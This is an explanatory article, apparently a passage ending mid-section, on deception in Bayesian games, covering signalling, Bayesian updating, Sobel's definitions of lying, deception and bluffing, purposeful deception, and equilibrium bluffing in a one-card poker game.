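# Purposeful deception in Bayesian games: when misleading an opponent improves the deceiver's own payoff

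## What is a Bayesian game, and how can a rational opponent be misled in one?

A Bayesian game is a mathematical model of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, in which at least one player knows something relevant that another does not. Before anyone learns this information, all the players assign the same probabilities to what it might be. For example, a poker player knows her own cards, and the owner of a used car knows whether its gearbox is failing. The opponent draws conclusions from what the informed player does, so she has a reason to choose her actions partly for the conclusions they produce. Sometimes this gives her a reason to choose an action that leaves the opponent with a less accurate picture of the truth.

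Misleading an opponent may or may not improve the deceiver's own payoff. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (Pan, Guan and colleagues, 2026) calls deception purposeful when a player uses it only where it improves her own performance. The paper contrasts this with "deception for the sake of deception", which manipulates the opponent's beliefs at the expense of performance. Telling the two apart requires a model that defines beliefs, actions and payoffs exactly. The Bayesian game, which dates from the 1960s, is such a model.

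### Harsanyi's model

Early game theory dealt almost entirely with players who knew the rules and each other's payoffs. Dropping that assumption seemed to lead to an infinite regress. If two firms are in a price war and neither knows the other's costs, the first firm's price depends on what it believes about the second firm's costs. It also depends on what it believes the second firm believes about the first firm's costs, and so on through further beliefs about beliefs, without end.

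In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), the economist John Harsanyi avoided the regress by replacing players' beliefs about each other's beliefs with a single lottery. Before play begins, "nature" (a name for chance) draws a type for each player from a joint probability distribution that everyone knows. A firm's type includes everything private about it: its costs, its finances, and how much it has found out about its rival. Each player sees her own type but not the other's. Players who were unsure of the rules are now unsure only of the result of a chance move that has already happened, much as card players don't know each other's hands. Game theorists already knew how to handle that kind of uncertainty.

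The starting distribution is called the prior. A strategy in a Bayesian game is a rule that gives an action for every type the player might have had. Even a player who knows she is strong must specify what she would have done if weak, because her opponent doesn't know her type and can only interpret her action by considering how likely each type was to take it.

Payoffs can depend on types as well as actions, and players maximise their expected payoff. The informed player's expected payoff can be calculated either for the type she knows she has or as an average over all her types, weighted by the prior. These two measures can rank strategies differently, because a strategy can do well for one type and badly for another.

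The shared prior is a strong assumption. Harsanyi relaxed it in the later part of the work, and *Existence of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (2025) gives a condition under which equilibria still exist without it. The assumption is useful for studying deception, though, because without it an opponent could be mistaken simply from starting with the wrong probabilities, whereas with it any misleading has to come from the play itself.

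### Costly signals and cheap talk

Most models of deception have one informed player and one opponent. Kreps and Sobel (1994), in *Signalling*, set out the standard form. Nature draws a type *t* with probability *p(t)*. The informed player learns *t* and sends a signal *s*. The opponent sees *s*, but not *t*, and replies with an action *a*. Both players' payoffs may depend on *t*, *s* and *a*.

The running example is a used car that is either a "peach" or a "lemon". The seller knows which but cannot prove it, and can offer to pay for all repairs for up to four months. This promise costs the seller more if the car is a lemon, so the buyer can infer something from a long warranty that they couldn't infer from the seller's word alone.

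In cheap talk, the players' payoffs don't depend directly on the signal. Cheap talk can still convey information when the two players' interests partly agree. In the model in *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982), the sender privately observes a number and, in equilibrium, effectively reports only the interval that contains it. The closer the two players' preferences, the more intervals an equilibrium can have. But every cheap-talk game also has a "babbling" equilibrium, in which the signal carries no information and the opponent acts on the prior.

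Deception is less worthwhile when it uses up the deceiver's time or resources. A false signal on a computer network can take almost none of either. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker on the ground who must reach one of two sites while a defender watches and allocates resources between them. The attacker's type is the true goal. Each step towards the wrong site takes time, which the defender can use to reinforce the right one.

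### Opposed interests and random play

Rostobaya and colleagues' game is zero-sum, so one player's gain is the other's loss, and the attacker does not want to share her private information. She still wants to use it, but doing so tends to reveal it. If she always takes the shortest path to her true goal, the defender can infer the goal from the path. She can hide the goal by moving the same way whatever it is, but then at least one type of attacker may have to take a detour.

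A player using a mixed strategy chooses among actions at random, with fixed probabilities that may differ from type to type. For instance, a weak player might imitate a strong one half the time. The opponent can know this rate and still not know whether he is facing an imitation in a particular game. A player who mixes in equilibrium must expect the same payoff from each action she mixes over, since otherwise she would take the better one.

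### Equilibrium as best replies plus Bayesian beliefs

The standard solution for these games is perfect Bayesian equilibrium. It imposes two conditions.

1. **Best replies.** Each type of the informed player chooses only signals that maximise her expected payoff, given how the opponent responds. After each signal, the opponent chooses a reply that maximises his expected payoff, given his beliefs about the type.
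2. **Bayesian beliefs.** The opponent derives those beliefs from the prior and the informed player's strategy by Bayes' rule, wherever the rule applies.

Write σ(*s* | *t*) for the probability that type *t* sends signal *s*. Bayes' rule gives the opponent's posterior, his probability for type *t* after seeing *s*:

$$\mu(t \mid s) = \frac{p(t)\,\sigma(s \mid t)}{\sum_{t'} p(t')\,\sigma(s \mid t')}$$

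The numerator is the chance that the player is of type *t* and sends *s*, and the denominator is the total chance of seeing *s*. Both depend on the strategy σ, which makes such games difficult to solve. The opponent's beliefs depend on the informed player's strategy, but her best strategy depends on how those beliefs make him act, so one has to find both at once.

The words "wherever the rule applies" are needed because the formula's denominator is zero for a signal that no type ever sends. Kreps and Sobel show that if nothing constrains the reply to such a signal, the opponent could threaten to "blow up the world" on seeing it. The informed player would then never send it, so the opponent would never have to carry out the threat. Requiring a best reply to *some* belief after every signal rules this out, but the opponent can still hold very pessimistic beliefs about signals that nobody sends.

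Equilibria fall into three kinds according to how much the signal reveals:

- In a **separating** equilibrium the types send different signals, so the opponent learns the type.
- In a **pooling** equilibrium all types send the same signal, and he is left with the prior.
- In a **partly separating** equilibrium the signal reveals something but not everything. One type may, for example, randomise between a signal that gives her away and a signal that another type also sends.

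A single game can have all three kinds of equilibrium. Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare show that the job-market game, in which workers use schooling to signal ability, has a continuum of separating equilibria, a continuum of pooling ones, and some partly separating ones. So the claim that deception happens "in equilibrium" is incomplete without specifying which equilibrium. Two-player zero-sum games are simpler in this respect because each player's expected payoff is the same in every equilibrium.

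### One update, worked through

Suppose the informed player is either strong or weak, with probability 1/2 each. She can signal "strong" or "weak". The strong type always signals "strong", while the weak type sends each signal half the time.

In 100 typical plays of this game, the player is strong in 50 and sends the signal "strong" in all 50. She is weak in the other 50 and sends "strong" in 25 of them. The opponent therefore sees "strong" 75 times, and it is true in 50 of them. After seeing it, his posterior probability that she is strong is 50/75, or 2/3. After the signal "weak", which only a weak player sends, that probability is 0.

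Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, uses an example with this same structure and notes that it is easy to find payoffs that make it an equilibrium. For example, the opponent might gain by challenging when the probability of strength is below 2/3 and by backing off when it is above. At the prior of 1/2, he would challenge everybody. After the signal "strong", his posterior is exactly 2/3, so challenging is no better than backing off. If the weak type sent the signal any more often, the posterior would drop below 2/3, and he would challenge every time, so the imitation would stop working.

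The table shows how the weak type's rate of imitation changes what the opponent believes.

| Weak type signals "strong" | Opponent sees "strong" | Posterior on strong after that signal | Share of all plays in which a weak player sends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| 1/4 of the time | 5/8 | 4/5 | 1/8 |
| 1/2 of the time | 3/4 | 2/3 | 1/4 |
| Always | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The top row is separating and the bottom row is pooling. Between them, the weak type faces a trade-off because imitating strength more often makes each imitation less convincing.

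### Right on average and wrong in particular cases

It is easy to explain how a player can exploit an opponent with mistaken beliefs, and Harsanyi devoted a section of the paper's second part to it. The opponent in the example, however, knows the prior and how often the weak type imitates the strong one, and he does the arithmetic correctly, so it seems paradoxical that anyone can deceive him.

Look first at what Bayes' rule guarantees. The opponent reaches a posterior of 2/3 in three quarters of plays and a posterior of 0 in the remaining quarter:

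$$\tfrac{3}{4} \times \tfrac{2}{3} + \tfrac{1}{4} \times 0 = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

The opponent's average posterior equals the prior under any signaling strategy. Multiplying the posterior μ(*t* | *s*) by the probability of seeing *s* cancels the denominator of Bayes' rule and leaves *p(t)*σ(*s* | *t*). Each type's signal probabilities sum to one, so summing over all signals gives *p(t)*. Therefore, no strategy can make a rational opponent who knows that strategy overestimate strength on average.

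However, the average covers both types, and the player has only one type in any single play. In 25 of the 100 plays, she is weak but signals "strong", and the probability the opponent gives to her being weak falls from 1/2 to 1/3. Deception in equilibrium occurs in these plays, where his new belief is the best one available given what he saw but is further from the truth than the one he started with.

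He could protect himself by ignoring the signal, but he would do worse overall. Suppose he only wants to guess the type. He is right in 75 plays out of 100 if he takes the signal at face value, and in 50 if he ignores it. His 25 errors when he trusts the signal are exactly the plays in which a weak player imitates a strong one, and he accepts them because he would make more errors without it. Sobel describes the same predicament in cheap talk, where the opponent knows that some messages will lead him to a worse decision, but his only alternative is babbling, which leaves him worse off overall.

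Not everyone would call this deception. Sobel quotes Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, who tie deception to false beliefs and regard such beliefs as "clearly incompatible with traditional equilibrium analysis". They count a belief as false when it conflicts with the prior and the strategies, so by their definition the opponent's belief of 2/3 is not false. Sobel instead judges the belief against the state that has occurred. Much of this disagreement is about how to define deception, and it doesn't change what happens in the 25 plays.

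*Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!*, an online forum essay, considers a predator that copies the mating flash of its firefly prey. Once the prey have adapted to the copying, a flash means "mate or predator", which raises the question of whether it still deceives. One reader replied with a simpler case. Suppose 49% of people are good, 49% are evil but truthful, and 2% are evil liars. You ask a stranger whether she is good, and she says yes. Since 51% of people would say yes, and 49 in 51 of those are good, you should be about 96% confident that she is good. If she is one of the liars, her lie has misled you even though you calculated correctly. This seems right, because she only needs to mislead you in this encounter, even if your beliefs are accurate on average across everyone you might have met.

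Moving beliefs in this way can benefit the player who does it because it can change the opponent's average action even though her average belief stays the same. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor and a judge who both put the probability of guilt at 0.3. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, so without evidence she always acquits. The prosecutor picks an investigation that always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so three times in seven when he is innocent. It points to guilt in 60% of cases, where the judge's posterior is 0.5, and to innocence in the rest, where it is 0. Her average belief is therefore still 0.3, but she now convicts 60% of defendants while knowing that 70% are innocent.

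The law obliges the prosecutor to report whatever the investigation finds, so he cannot change course after seeing the result. This commitment is an advantage that the informed player in a Bayesian game usually lacks. The weak player already knows she is weak when she chooses her signal, so she will imitate the strong type only if doing so raises her own payoff. Her imitation also affects the strong type. If the weak type always told the truth, the opponent would be certain that a strong player was strong, but with imitation the opponent assigns this a probability of only 2/3. The averaging property therefore determines which beliefs the informed player can produce, but not whether she gains by producing them.

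## What counts as deception, and must it benefit the deceiver?

Words such as "lie", "mislead" and "bluff" overlap in everyday speech, so asking whether a deceiver has to gain anything can easily lead to an argument about vocabulary. Sobel gives separate definitions of lying, deception, damage, charade and bluff. He borrows the philosopher J. L. Austin's distinction between what a speaker says, how the audience takes it, and what happens as a result. Identifying a lie requires knowing only the truth and the accepted meanings of words, while identifying deception also requires knowing the opponent's beliefs. The definitions of damage, charade and bluff also depend on payoffs.

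All five apply to the game from the last section, in which a strong player always signals "strong" and a weak player does so half the time. Suppose the payoffs are these:

- The opponent gets 2 from challenging a weak player, −1 from challenging a strong one, and 0 from backing off.
- The informed player gets 2 if he backs off. If he challenges, she gets 1 when strong and 0 when weak.
- Signalling "strong" costs a weak player 1 and a strong player nothing.

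After the signal "strong", the opponent's posterior probability that the player is strong is 2/3. His expected payoff from challenging is then 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 2 = 0, the same as from backing off. If he backs off half the time, a weak player expects 2 × 1/2 − 1 = 0 from signalling "strong", the same as she gets from signalling "weak" and facing a certain challenge. A strong player expects 1.5 from "strong" and only 1 from "weak". Nobody gains by switching, so this is an equilibrium.

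### Lies

Sobel assumes that the players share a language. For every set of types *T* there is a message, written *s*<sub>*T*</sub>, whose accepted meaning is "my type is in *T*". When a player of type *t* sends it, the message is a lie if

$$t \notin T$$

and true otherwise. It is the whole truth if *T* contains *t* and nothing else. A weak player who signals "strong" is therefore lying. If she said "I am either strong or weak", she would be telling the truth but not the whole truth.

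Sobel's definition of lying does not depend on the speaker's motive or the audience's reaction. Ironic remarks therefore usually count as lies, which many people would find odd. Several philosophers instead require an intention to deceive. Sobel cites an experiment in which the linguists Coleman and Kay asked people to judge eight short stories. The stories varied in whether a statement was false, whether the speaker believed it was false, and whether the speaker meant to deceive. All three affected the judgments, but the speaker's belief mattered most. This gives Sobel's definition some support as an account of ordinary usage, but it also suggests that people care about intention.

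### Deceptive messages

A message is deceptive, in Sobel's sense, if the player could have sent another one that would have left the opponent's beliefs nearer the truth. Formally, *s* is deceptive for type *t* if there is an alternative *s′*, after which the opponent would give the true type some probability, such that

$$\mu(\cdot \mid s) = p\,\mu(\cdot \mid s') + (1-p)\,\rho, \qquad 0 \le p < 1, \quad \rho(t) = 0$$

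Here ρ stands for beliefs that rule out the true type, and the beliefs after *s* are a blend of ρ and the beliefs after *s′*. With only two types, the condition reduces to μ(*t* | *s*) < μ(*t* | *s′*).

In the example, a weak player could have signalled "weak", which would have made the opponent certain that she was weak. After "strong", he gives only a 1/3 probability to her being weak. The equation holds with *p* = 1/3 and all of ρ's weight on "strong", so her signal is deceptive. A strong player sends the same signal and also leaves the opponent unsure, but she isn't deceiving him, because her only other signal would have convinced him that she was weak.

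The comparison is with another message, not with the prior. The difference matters when a player reveals only part of what she knows. Suppose a seller could show the buyer a full inspection report but shows him only the favourable pages. He may know more than he did before, but by Sobel's definition she has deceived him, because the full report would have informed him better. Sobel considers using the prior as the benchmark but rejects it, partly because a message could then be deceptive even when the opponent would have believed the same thing whatever the player sent.

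"Nearer the truth" is harder to define with three or more types, because an opponent who gives the truth a lower probability can still make a better decision. Suppose a car won't start because the battery is dead. The owner can afford one repair and benefits only if it is the right one. A mechanic who knows the fault can send him one of two messages.

| Possible fault | Value of the right repair | Belief after message 1 | Expected value | Belief after message 2 | Expected value |
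|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Battery (true) | 2 | 1/2 | 1 | 2/5 | 4/5 |
| Fuse | 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/5 | 3/5 |
| Engine | 5 | 1/4 | 5/4 | 0 | 0 |

After message 1, the owner replaces the engine. After message 2, he is less confident that the battery is at fault, but he replaces the battery because he no longer has to worry about the engine. Message 2 is not deceptive under the blending condition, though it would be if "deceptive" meant "lowers the probability of the truth".

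*On the Relation Between Damage and Deception* (Sobel, 2023) addresses this difficulty with a family of definitions, each suited to a different kind of decision. If the opponent only has to accept or reject a proposal, his beliefs are worse when they shift probability towards the wrong choice. If each state has one right action, as with the car repairs, the blending condition applies. Strong deception, the most demanding definition, requires the beliefs after *s′* to lie on a straight line between the beliefs after *s* and certainty about the truth. In that case, no opponent who acts sensibly on his beliefs does better with *s* than with *s′*, whatever his preferences. The right definition therefore depends on the opponent's decision, even though Sobel treats harm to him as a consequence of deception and not as part of it.

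### Lies that don't deceive and truths that do

Suppose every strong player says "weak", every weak player says "strong", and the opponent knows this. The opponent can then work out each player's true type from the lie. Inflated letters of recommendation work similarly when readers know how much to discount them.

Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), in *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, show how systematic exaggeration can arise when lying is costly. In a simple case of their model, a sender observes a number *x* and reports a number *m*. The receiver then chooses an action *y*. He wants *y* to equal *x*, but she wants it to be higher by an amount *b*. Her payoff is

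$$-(y - x - b)^2 - k(m - x)^2$$

where the second term is the cost of misreporting, such as a legal penalty or a bad conscience. If *x* has no upper or lower limit, there is an equilibrium in which she always reports *x* + *b*/*k* and the receiver subtracts *b*/*k*. To see why she doesn't exaggerate further, suppose she raises her report slightly. The receiver's action rises by the same amount, which benefits her at a rate of 2*b*. Her cost of lying rises at a rate of 2*k* × *b*/*k*, which is also 2*b*, so the two effects cancel. Every report is false, but the receiver always works out the true number.

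This is a separating equilibrium, and no separating equilibrium contains deception, because each type's signal leads the opponent to give her true type a probability of 1 and no other signal could bring his beliefs closer to the truth. Pooling also involves no deception if the opponent would believe the same thing after every available signal. But if some unused signal would have revealed a player's type, she deceives him by sending the same signal as the other types. Sobel's example is a highly able worker who could prove her ability but finds the proof too expensive.

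Truthful signals can also deceive. *Deceived while Rational?* (Crawford, 2019) retells an episode from the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*. The defeated general Cao Cao can flee by an easy main road or by the awful Huarong Road. His pursuer, Kongming, waits in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao assumes that the fires are a trick, takes the Huarong Road, and runs into the ambush. The fires accurately signaled where Kongming was, and they misled Cao Cao only because he expected a lie.

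More ordinary methods of deception are partial truths, silence and claims of ignorance, which *Deceptive Communication* (Alempaki, Burdea and Read, 2021) compares with direct lies. In 1998 Bill Clinton told an interviewer that "there is no improper relationship" with Monica Lewinsky. The present tense made the statement defensible, but many listeners took it to mean that there had never been one.

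Deception doesn't require a statement. Sobel discusses a model of feints in which an attacker divides her forces between two fronts and a defender sees only an imperfect signal of her choice. In equilibrium she sometimes deceives him about which front matters more, but she never lies, because troop movements have no accepted meaning.

### Damage

Damage concerns the opponent's decision. Write *a(s)* for his response to the signal *s*. The signal is damaging for type *t* if there is an alternative *s′* such that

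$$U_R(t, a(s)) < U_R(t, a(s'))$$

where *U<sub>R</sub>* is his expected payoff when the true type is *t*. In the strong-and-weak game, he challenges half the time after "strong", which gives him an average of 1 when the player is in fact weak. If she had signalled "weak", he would have challenged every time and got 2. Her deception therefore costs him 1.

Deception can also occur without damage, as when the opponent's beliefs get worse but his actions don't change. Sobel proves that no equilibrium message is damaging when the two players have identical interests. He also allows for kindly deception, as when a doctor withholds the details of a terminal diagnosis to protect a patient from painful news. The patient has worse beliefs than he could have had, but the doctor hasn't acted for her own advantage.

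### Charades and bluffs

By these definitions, a player can lie, deceive and do damage without benefiting. Sobel says explicitly that deception need not help the sender or hurt the receiver. Only his last two definitions refer to the sender's payoff.

A charade is an act that the player would not choose if the opponent knew her type. In games where she chooses nothing except her signal, write *a*\*(*t*) for the opponent's best action when he knows that her type is *t*. The signal *s* is a charade if there is an alternative *s′* such that

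$$U_S(t, s, a^*(t)) < U_S(t, s', a^*(t))$$

where *U<sub>S</sub>* is her own payoff. A bluff is a charade that is also deceptive. An opponent who knows that a player is weak will challenge her whatever she signals. She would then get −1 from "strong" and 0 from "weak", so signalling "strong" is a charade. It also misleads him, so it is a bluff.

The sender who exaggerates by *b*/*k* engages in a charade but isn't bluffing. If the receiver knew *x*, she would report it accurately to avoid the cost of lying. Charades can occur even between players who want the same thing. Suppose two partners both want the action to match the type, and one of the two available messages is free while the other costs 0.1. If the receiver knew the type, no sender would use the costly message. When he doesn't know it, one type has to send that message so that he can tell the types apart.

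Deception can also occur without a charade. In cheap talk, messages are free. If the opponent knows the type, he takes the same action whatever the message, so every message gives the sender the same payoff. No message can then be a charade, and therefore none can be a bluff. This is an awkward result if bluffs are supposed to capture deception that benefits the sender, because a free lie may help her a great deal in a particular play. (In the standard cheap-talk model, she would still do better on average if the receiver knew the truth.)

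Sobel's standard example of a bluff is a poker player making a large bet on a poor hand. If the other players knew her hand, they would call the bet and she would lose. His definition is broader than a poker player's and includes a small bet on a strong hand, which other economists call sandbagging, if it misleads the opponent and she would have bet differently with her cards face up. In two-player zero-sum games, an informed player who mixes in equilibrium is nearly always bluffing in this sense, and a pure-strategy equilibrium contains no bluffs.

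But a bluff need not leave the bluffer better off than if the opponent knew everything. The weak player expects 0 when she signals "strong". She would also get 0 if he knew she was weak, because she would then signal "weak" and face a challenge. Calling her act a bluff implies that it makes sense only because he doesn't know her type, but not that she profits from his ignorance.

### Definitions that require a benefit

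Kartik and colleagues' definition of deception requires false beliefs, which rules out deception in standard equilibrium. The deceiver must also induce those beliefs through communication and exploit them "to one's own advantage". Kartik and colleagues expressly exclude bluffing in poker, where they regard the opponent's belief as imprecise but not incorrect.

Kartik and colleagues start from the problem that financial analysts make overoptimistic recommendations and some investors believe them. In the standard cheap-talk model, investors know about the bias and adjust for it, so on average nobody is fooled. Kartik and colleagues therefore add credulous investors, who take recommendations literally, and use the word "deception" only when these investors are misled.

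Sobel reads the advantage in their definition as a by-product. If the sender always does what is best for her, any false belief she creates will suit her, so requiring an advantage excludes very little. The requirement matters much more if she can have other reasons for misleading people. Examples are the doctor and a player instructed to confuse an observer as much as possible, whether or not the confusion helps her reach her goal.

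Military writers have a practical reason to include the benefit in the definition, because a feint uses troops that might be needed elsewhere. In *Deception in Game Theory*, a survey written at the US Air Force Institute of Technology, Davis (2016) defines deception as a deliberate activity meant to mislead others into actions that benefit the deceiver. The benefit only has to be intended, so a failed deception still counts as deception. Davis describes the expected gain in payoff as a natural measure of how desirable a deceptive strategy is, but argues that planners should also consider the resources it uses and the risk of exposure. Decision theorists similarly value a deception by how payoffs change when the victim misjudges the probability of each state, and have illustrated this with the planning for the Normandy landings of 1944.

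A voting game from Davis's survey shows a benefit of this kind. Three voters choose between options X, Y and Z, and the first voter breaks any three-way tie. Their true rankings are:

- **Voter 1:** X, then Y, then Z
- **Voter 2:** Y, then Z, then X
- **Voter 3:** Z, then X, then Y

If everyone voted for their favourite, there would be a three-way tie, which voter 1 would break by choosing X, voter 2's last choice. Voter 2 therefore votes for Z, and Z wins, so voter 1's power to break ties leaves her with her worst option. Suppose instead that she falsely announces that she prefers Y to X. Voter 2 then votes for Y and voter 3 for X. Voter 1 can vote for Y and get her second choice without revealing her lie, or vote for X and get her first choice but reveal that she lied.

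Game theorists call the first kind of deception tacit and the second revealed. In *Deception in 2 × 2 Games*, Brams (1977) classified games in which two players have two strategies each. In 22% of them, at least one player can guarantee herself a better outcome only through tacit deception. Brams also suggested that the United States might have benefited from being deceived by the Soviet Union in the Cuban missile crisis. Deception can therefore benefit the deceiver without harming the deceived, so a definition that requires the benefit needn't also require harm.

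### Definitions based on harm, intention or reward

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) considers how deception affects the consumer and doesn't require that the seller profit. According to Sobel, its three conditions are that a practice is likely to mislead, that it does so from the point of view of a consumer who acts reasonably, and that it has a material effect on the consumer. Sobel thinks it sensible for the FTC to include the effect, since its purpose is to protect consumers, and he calls a practice that meets all three conditions "damaging". He also points out that "reasonable" could describe a consumer who takes claims literally or one who discounts them as game theory would predict. An advertisement might deceive only the first.

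Two of the FTC's cases involved messages it did not prove false. Kellogg advertised that children who ate Frosted Mini-Wheats were 20% more attentive than children who skipped breakfast. As Sobel recounts, the FTC accepted that this was not literally false but argued that it was misleading. Half of the subjects in Kellogg's study showed no increase in attentiveness, and only about a tenth improved significantly. Machinima paid people to include Xbox footage in online videos and asked them not to reveal the payments. There was no evidence that their reviews were false, but viewers might have trusted the reviews less if they had known about the payments.

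Philosophers disagree about what separates deception from an accident. Sobel draws on a survey by James Mahon in which every definition involves intentionally causing a false belief, and none refers directly to the consequences. These definitions work well for people, but a predator that copies a firefly's mating flash presumably has no intentions about anyone's beliefs. Philosophers who study animal signals therefore need another way to distinguish deception from a signal that happens to mislead.

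A common criterion for deception is that it benefits the sender. Brian Skyrms, a philosopher who applies game theory to signalling, counts misinformation as deception when the sender transmits it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense. *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* explains that this doesn't require a mind, because a "reward" is anything that makes a behaviour more frequent. If an animal's misleading flashes bring it food, evolution will produce more of them, so the benefit explains why the misleading continues.

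The objections concern both parts of Skyrms's definition. Requiring a loss to the receiver excludes a doctor who deceives a patient for the patient's good. Requiring a benefit to the sender excludes a malicious person who misleads others even though she ends up worse off. The philosopher Don Fallis has also objected that some of Skyrms's examples merely leave the receiver less informed than she could have been, which he doesn't regard as misleading her. The same objection applies to Sobel's definition, since his benchmark is also the most informative message the player could have sent.

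The benefit condition is most useful when the deceiver has no intentions to examine. For a human player whose payoffs are known, it seems better to leave the condition out, so that whether an act was deception and whether it raised the player's payoff remain separate questions.

### Purposeful deception

Pan and colleagues separate these questions by using "deception" for misleading an opponent and "purposeful" for benefiting from it. In their game, a defender knows which of several assets is real and can put resources on decoys. Her payoff includes no separate reward for misleading the attacker. Her deception is purposeful if it arises in a perfect Bayesian equilibrium because influencing his beliefs, and through them his actions, improves that payoff.

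"Deception for the sake of deception" arises when a designer rewards a player for deceiving, for example by telling her to maximise some measure of how wrong or unsure the observer is. She may then keep misleading him after it has stopped being useful, and her performance suffers. This can look identical to purposeful deception from outside, since both may commit the same resources to the same decoy, but the player is maximising something different.

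Purposeful deception is also different from a bluff. Sobel tests for a bluff by checking whether a player of a given type would still choose a particular act if the opponent knew the truth. Pan and colleagues look at how well the whole strategy performs. A strategy can do well overall even if it includes an act that looks wasteful on its own, such as protecting a decoy.

Misleading an opponent and profiting are separate matters, so all four combinations are possible.

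| | It pays | It doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **It misleads** | A defender puts some resources on a decoy and does better on average than if the attacker knew which asset was real (Pan and colleagues). | An attacker takes a long detour to hide her goal from a defender who has already committed all his resources. |
| **It doesn't mislead** | The seller of a sound car offers a long warranty. The buyer correctly infers that the car is sound and pays more for it. | Every player claims to be strong, so the opponent ignores the claim and acts on the prior. |

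## How can one test whether a deception serves the player?

Whether a deception benefits the player can depend on the alternative it is compared with. A bluffer could have told the truth in that one hand, or told the truth in every hand so that her opponent came to expect it, or the two of them could have played with the cards face up. A game with a single card shows why these comparisons can give different answers about the same bluff.

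### A one-card poker game

The game comes from a 1991 textbook by the economist Roger Myerson, and *A simple Poker game* sets it out in a form that software can read. Two players each put 1 into the pot. Player 1 draws a card, equally likely to be red or black, which only she sees. Red wins for her and black loses. She then either folds or raises by adding 1 to the pot. If she folds, the betting ends and the card decides who wins, whereas folding in ordinary poker gives up the pot. If she raises, player 2 can either pass, which gives her the pot, or meet the raise by adding 1, in which case the card decides.

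The game is zero-sum, and the table gives player 1's winnings.

| Card | She folds | She raises, he passes | She raises, he meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Black | −1 | 1 | −2 |

In *The Endgame in Poker*, Ferguson and Ferguson solve a general version of the game, with any ante, bet and chance of a winning card. The last round of betting in real poker sometimes comes close to this game. In their example from five-card stud, player 1 shows 5, 6, 7 and 8, and player 2 shows a pair of kings. Player 1 wins if her hidden card is a 4 or a 9 and loses otherwise, whatever player 2's hidden card is.

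Player 1 raises every red card, because raising on red is never worse than folding and is better if there is any chance that player 2 will meet. If she never raised on black, player 2 would know that a raise meant a red card and would always pass, so she could raise on black and win 1 instead of losing 1. If she always raised on black, he would learn nothing about her card from a raise. He would meet every time, since he would break even on average instead of losing 1, and she would do better to fold her black cards. Neither strategy is stable, so in equilibrium she mixes between raising and folding on black.

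Let *q* be the probability that she raises on black. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a raise comes from a red card is 1/(1 + *q*). Player 2 loses 1 if he passes. If he meets, he loses 2 to a red card and wins 2 from a black one. The two choices are equally good for him when

$$\frac{1}{1+q}\times(-2)+\frac{q}{1+q}\times 2=-1$$

which gives *q* = 1/3. After a raise, he then thinks the card is red with probability 3/4.

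Player 2 meets at the rate that makes Player 1 indifferent between raising and folding on a black card. If he meets with probability *m*, a raise on black earns her (1 − *m*) × 1 + *m* × (−2), or 1 − 3*m*, and folding earns her −1. These are equal when *m* = 2/3. At that rate, she expects 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 2 = 5/3 from a red card and −1 from a black one, an average of 1/3 per hand.

Each player's rate thus depends on the other's payoffs. Ferguson and Ferguson call this the Indifference Principle. When an opponent mixes in his optimal strategy, they advise, "play to make your opponent indifferent to which of those strategies he uses." Player 1 bluffs a third of the time because any other rate would give player 2 a reason to change what he does. As long as he meets 2/3 of raises, she earns the same at every bluffing rate.

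### How often should she bluff?

Suppose player 1 could commit herself to a rate *q*, and player 2 knew the rate and replied as well as he could. If he always passed, she would win 1 on every red card and on every black card she raised, and lose 1 on the rest, for an average of *q*. If he always met, she would win 2 on red, lose 2 on each bluff and lose 1 on each fold, for an average of (1 − *q*)/2. He picks whichever is lower, so her payoff is

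$$V(q)=\begin{cases} q & \text{if } q\le 1/3\\[2pt] (1-q)/2 & \text{if } q\ge 1/3\end{cases}$$

| Rate of bluffing on black (*q*) | Chance of red after a raise | His best reply | Average on red | Average on black | Overall average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Pass | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| 1/6 | 6/7 | Pass | 1 | −2/3 | 1/6 |
| 1/3 | 3/4 | Either (he meets 2/3 of the time in equilibrium) | 5/3 | −1 | 1/3 |
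| 2/3 | 3/5 | Meet | 2 | −5/3 | 1/6 |
| 1 | 1/2 | Meet | 2 | −2 | 0 |

Player 1's payoff rises until her bluffing rate, *q*, reaches 1/3 and then falls. At *q* = 1, player 2 learns nothing about her card from a raise. No other rate hides her card as well after a raise, but she earns no more than if she never bluffed. Because player 2 is still unsure of her card, he meets every raise, and she loses 2 each time he meets a bluff.

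Complete concealment can benefit the deceiver. Ferguson and Ferguson show that if the ante and the bet are equal and the chance of a winning card is at least 3/4, player 1 should raise every hand and player 2 should always pass. If the chance is 0.8, player 1 wins 1 every time, whereas honest play would win her 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. Player 2 still learns nothing from a raise, so he continues to believe that she probably has the winning card. How much she gains from his uncertainty depends on how he acts on it, which depends on the prior.

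How often she should bluff also depends on the stakes. With even odds, an ante of 1 and a raise of *b*, she should bluff on a fraction *b*/(2 + *b*) of her black cards, and her average winnings equal the same fraction. With a raise of 10, she bluffs on 5/6 of them, player 2 meets only one raise in six, and she wins an average of 5/6 of a unit per hand. She has to raise by the same amount on both cards, because otherwise the size of the raise could reveal her card. More rounds of betting also help her. If a second raise of 1 can follow the first, her average winnings are 3/5 by Ferguson and Ferguson's formulas. She starts a bluff on 3/5 of her black cards, and if player 2 meets the first raise, she continues only a third of those bluffs.

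The curve peaks at 1/3, which is also her equilibrium payoff, so being able to commit to a rate does not raise her payoff. The same is true of zero-sum games generally, but the prosecutor does gain from commitment in the game with the judge.

### Honesty against an opponent who doesn't change

When player 1 raises on black, player 2's probability that the card is black falls from 1/2 to 1/4. The raise misleads him, and it is a bluff in Sobel's sense because she would have folded if he could see the card. Suppose she stops bluffing and player 2 keeps meeting 2/3 of her raises.

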